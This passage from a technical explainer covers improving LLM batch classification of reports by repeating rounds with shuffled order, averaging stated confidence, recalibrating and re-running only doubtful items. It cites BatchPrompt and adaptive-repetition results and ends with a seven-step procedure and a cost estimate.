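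Averaging helps, probably because different neighbours and positions cause different errors, which partly cancel. It also breaks ties, since many passages get the same grade when only four are possible, and a mean of 15 grades can separate them. Stated percentages also cluster on a few values, so averaging could help the inspector in the same way, but Korikov and colleagues did not test percentages.

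#### Repeating only the doubtful items

An earlier method, which Microsoft researchers developed in 2023, combined shuffling with a rule for stopping early. Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024), in *BatchPrompt*, gave GPT-4 batches of yes-or-no questions about short passages, changed the order within each batch and took a majority vote. They also asked the model to mark each answer "confident" or "not confident". Once a question had received the same confident answer twice in a row, they dropped it from later rounds. GPT-4 was right on 90.6% of the questions when it answered them one at a time. In batches, its accuracy was:

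| Rounds | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 87.8% | 72.8% |
| Five | 90.6% | 82.8% |
| Nine | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| Up to five, dropping settled questions | 90.9% | 88.8% |

Repetition recovered all the accuracy lost to batching in batches of 32, and most of it in batches of 64. The test had only 320 questions, so the difference between 90.6% and 90.9% is a single question. Dropping settled questions also raised accuracy in batches of 64, probably because the remaining questions then shared a shorter prompt. With batches of 32, this version used about 28% of the input tokens needed to ask every question separately.

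Giving confident answers more weight in the vote made little difference. The model marked about 90% of its answers "confident", so most votes had the same weight. Early stopping can also make a repeated error the final answer. On another task, the best accuracy was 92.9% without early stopping and 91.7% with it.

Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, found larger reductions in calls when models chose between two candidates. The full procedure used 24 calls per pair, half with the candidates in each order. Stopping as soon as one candidate was ahead cut calls by 81%, to fewer than five, with about the same accuracy. Also using stated confidence to predict which ties would last cut calls by 87%, with a slight loss of accuracy. The rule works because, for nearly every pair, the model always chose the same winner in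 at least one of the two orders. A YES-or-NO question about one report has no candidates to swap, so the inspector can still stop early but can't use this exact rule.

### A procedure for the inspector

The following procedure is based on these results. No published experiment seems to have tested the whole procedure with stated percentages, and some steps have better support than others.

| Step | Support |
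|---|---|
| 1. Give each report a permanent code that the model repeats with its answer | Lin and colleagues found that answers went missing without numbered items |
| 2. Use a new random order and new batch-mates in every round | Experiments by Korikov and colleagues, with grades instead of percentages |
| 3. Convert every reply to P(YES) | Arithmetic, if the percentage is the chance that the answer is right |
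| 4. Average the P(YES) values | Tests by Merdjanovska and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, without batches |
| 5. Record the spread and the number of YES answers | Reasoning only |
| 6. Recalibrate the average on labelled reports | Many tests on single percentages, and Xu and colleagues on combined ones |
| 7. Repeat only the doubtful reports | Experiments by Lin and colleagues and Vardasbi and colleagues, with different stopping rules |

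The codes in step 1 should not be list positions. If a report is item 7 in one round and item 18 in the next, software can easily average percentages from different reports.

The simple mean is a sensible default for step 4 because it needs no cap and no estimate of the correlation between runs. The mean log-odds may do better when most percentages are near the ends of the scale. The inspector can compare the two methods on labelled reports without calling the model again.

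The spread in step 5 distinguishes batches with nearly the same average. Ten runs at "YES, 60%" have a mean of 60%. Six runs at "YES, 95%" and four at "NO, 95%" have a mean of 59%. In the first batch, every run gives the same low confidence, and more runs won't change the mean much. In the second, the runs give opposite answers with high confidence, perhaps because the definition of an incident is unclear. The second mean is also less certain, with a standard error of about 15 points.

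For step 6, the labelled reports need the same rounds and stopping rule as the rest. A correction fitted to single percentages may not suit averages, which are usually less extreme. For example, a single "YES, 95%" may come from one unusually confident run, whereas an average of 95% over five runs means nearly all of them were confident.

For step 7, the inspector could run every report twice and continue, up to five rounds, only if the two runs differ widely or the average is so close to the decision threshold that random variation could decide the answer. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, so it may be far from 50%. With the 17% threshold calculated earlier, a report at 15% needs another run more than a report at 60% does. When the threshold is near 50%, a gap of 20 points between the average and the threshold is a reasonable starting value for stopping. A 17% threshold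 needs a smaller gap, since no average can be 20 points below it.

If a fifth of the reports go through all five rounds and the rest stop after two, the average is 2 + 0.2 × 3, or 2.6 rounds per report. For the short items described earlier, sent in batches of 20, this uses 390 input tokens per item, compared with 1,100 for sending each item alone once. The inspector's long reports would use about 2.6 times as many tokens as in a single round.

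Before paying for this, the inspector should run about 200 labelled reports through five rounds and compare the Brier score of one round with that of the average, after recalibrating both on other labelled reports. The inspector can use the same data to calculate how correlated the errors are between rounds, where the error is P(YES) minus the true answer, coded 1 for YES and 0 for NO. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging five rounds helps only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones, and the money would be better spent on having a person check more reports.
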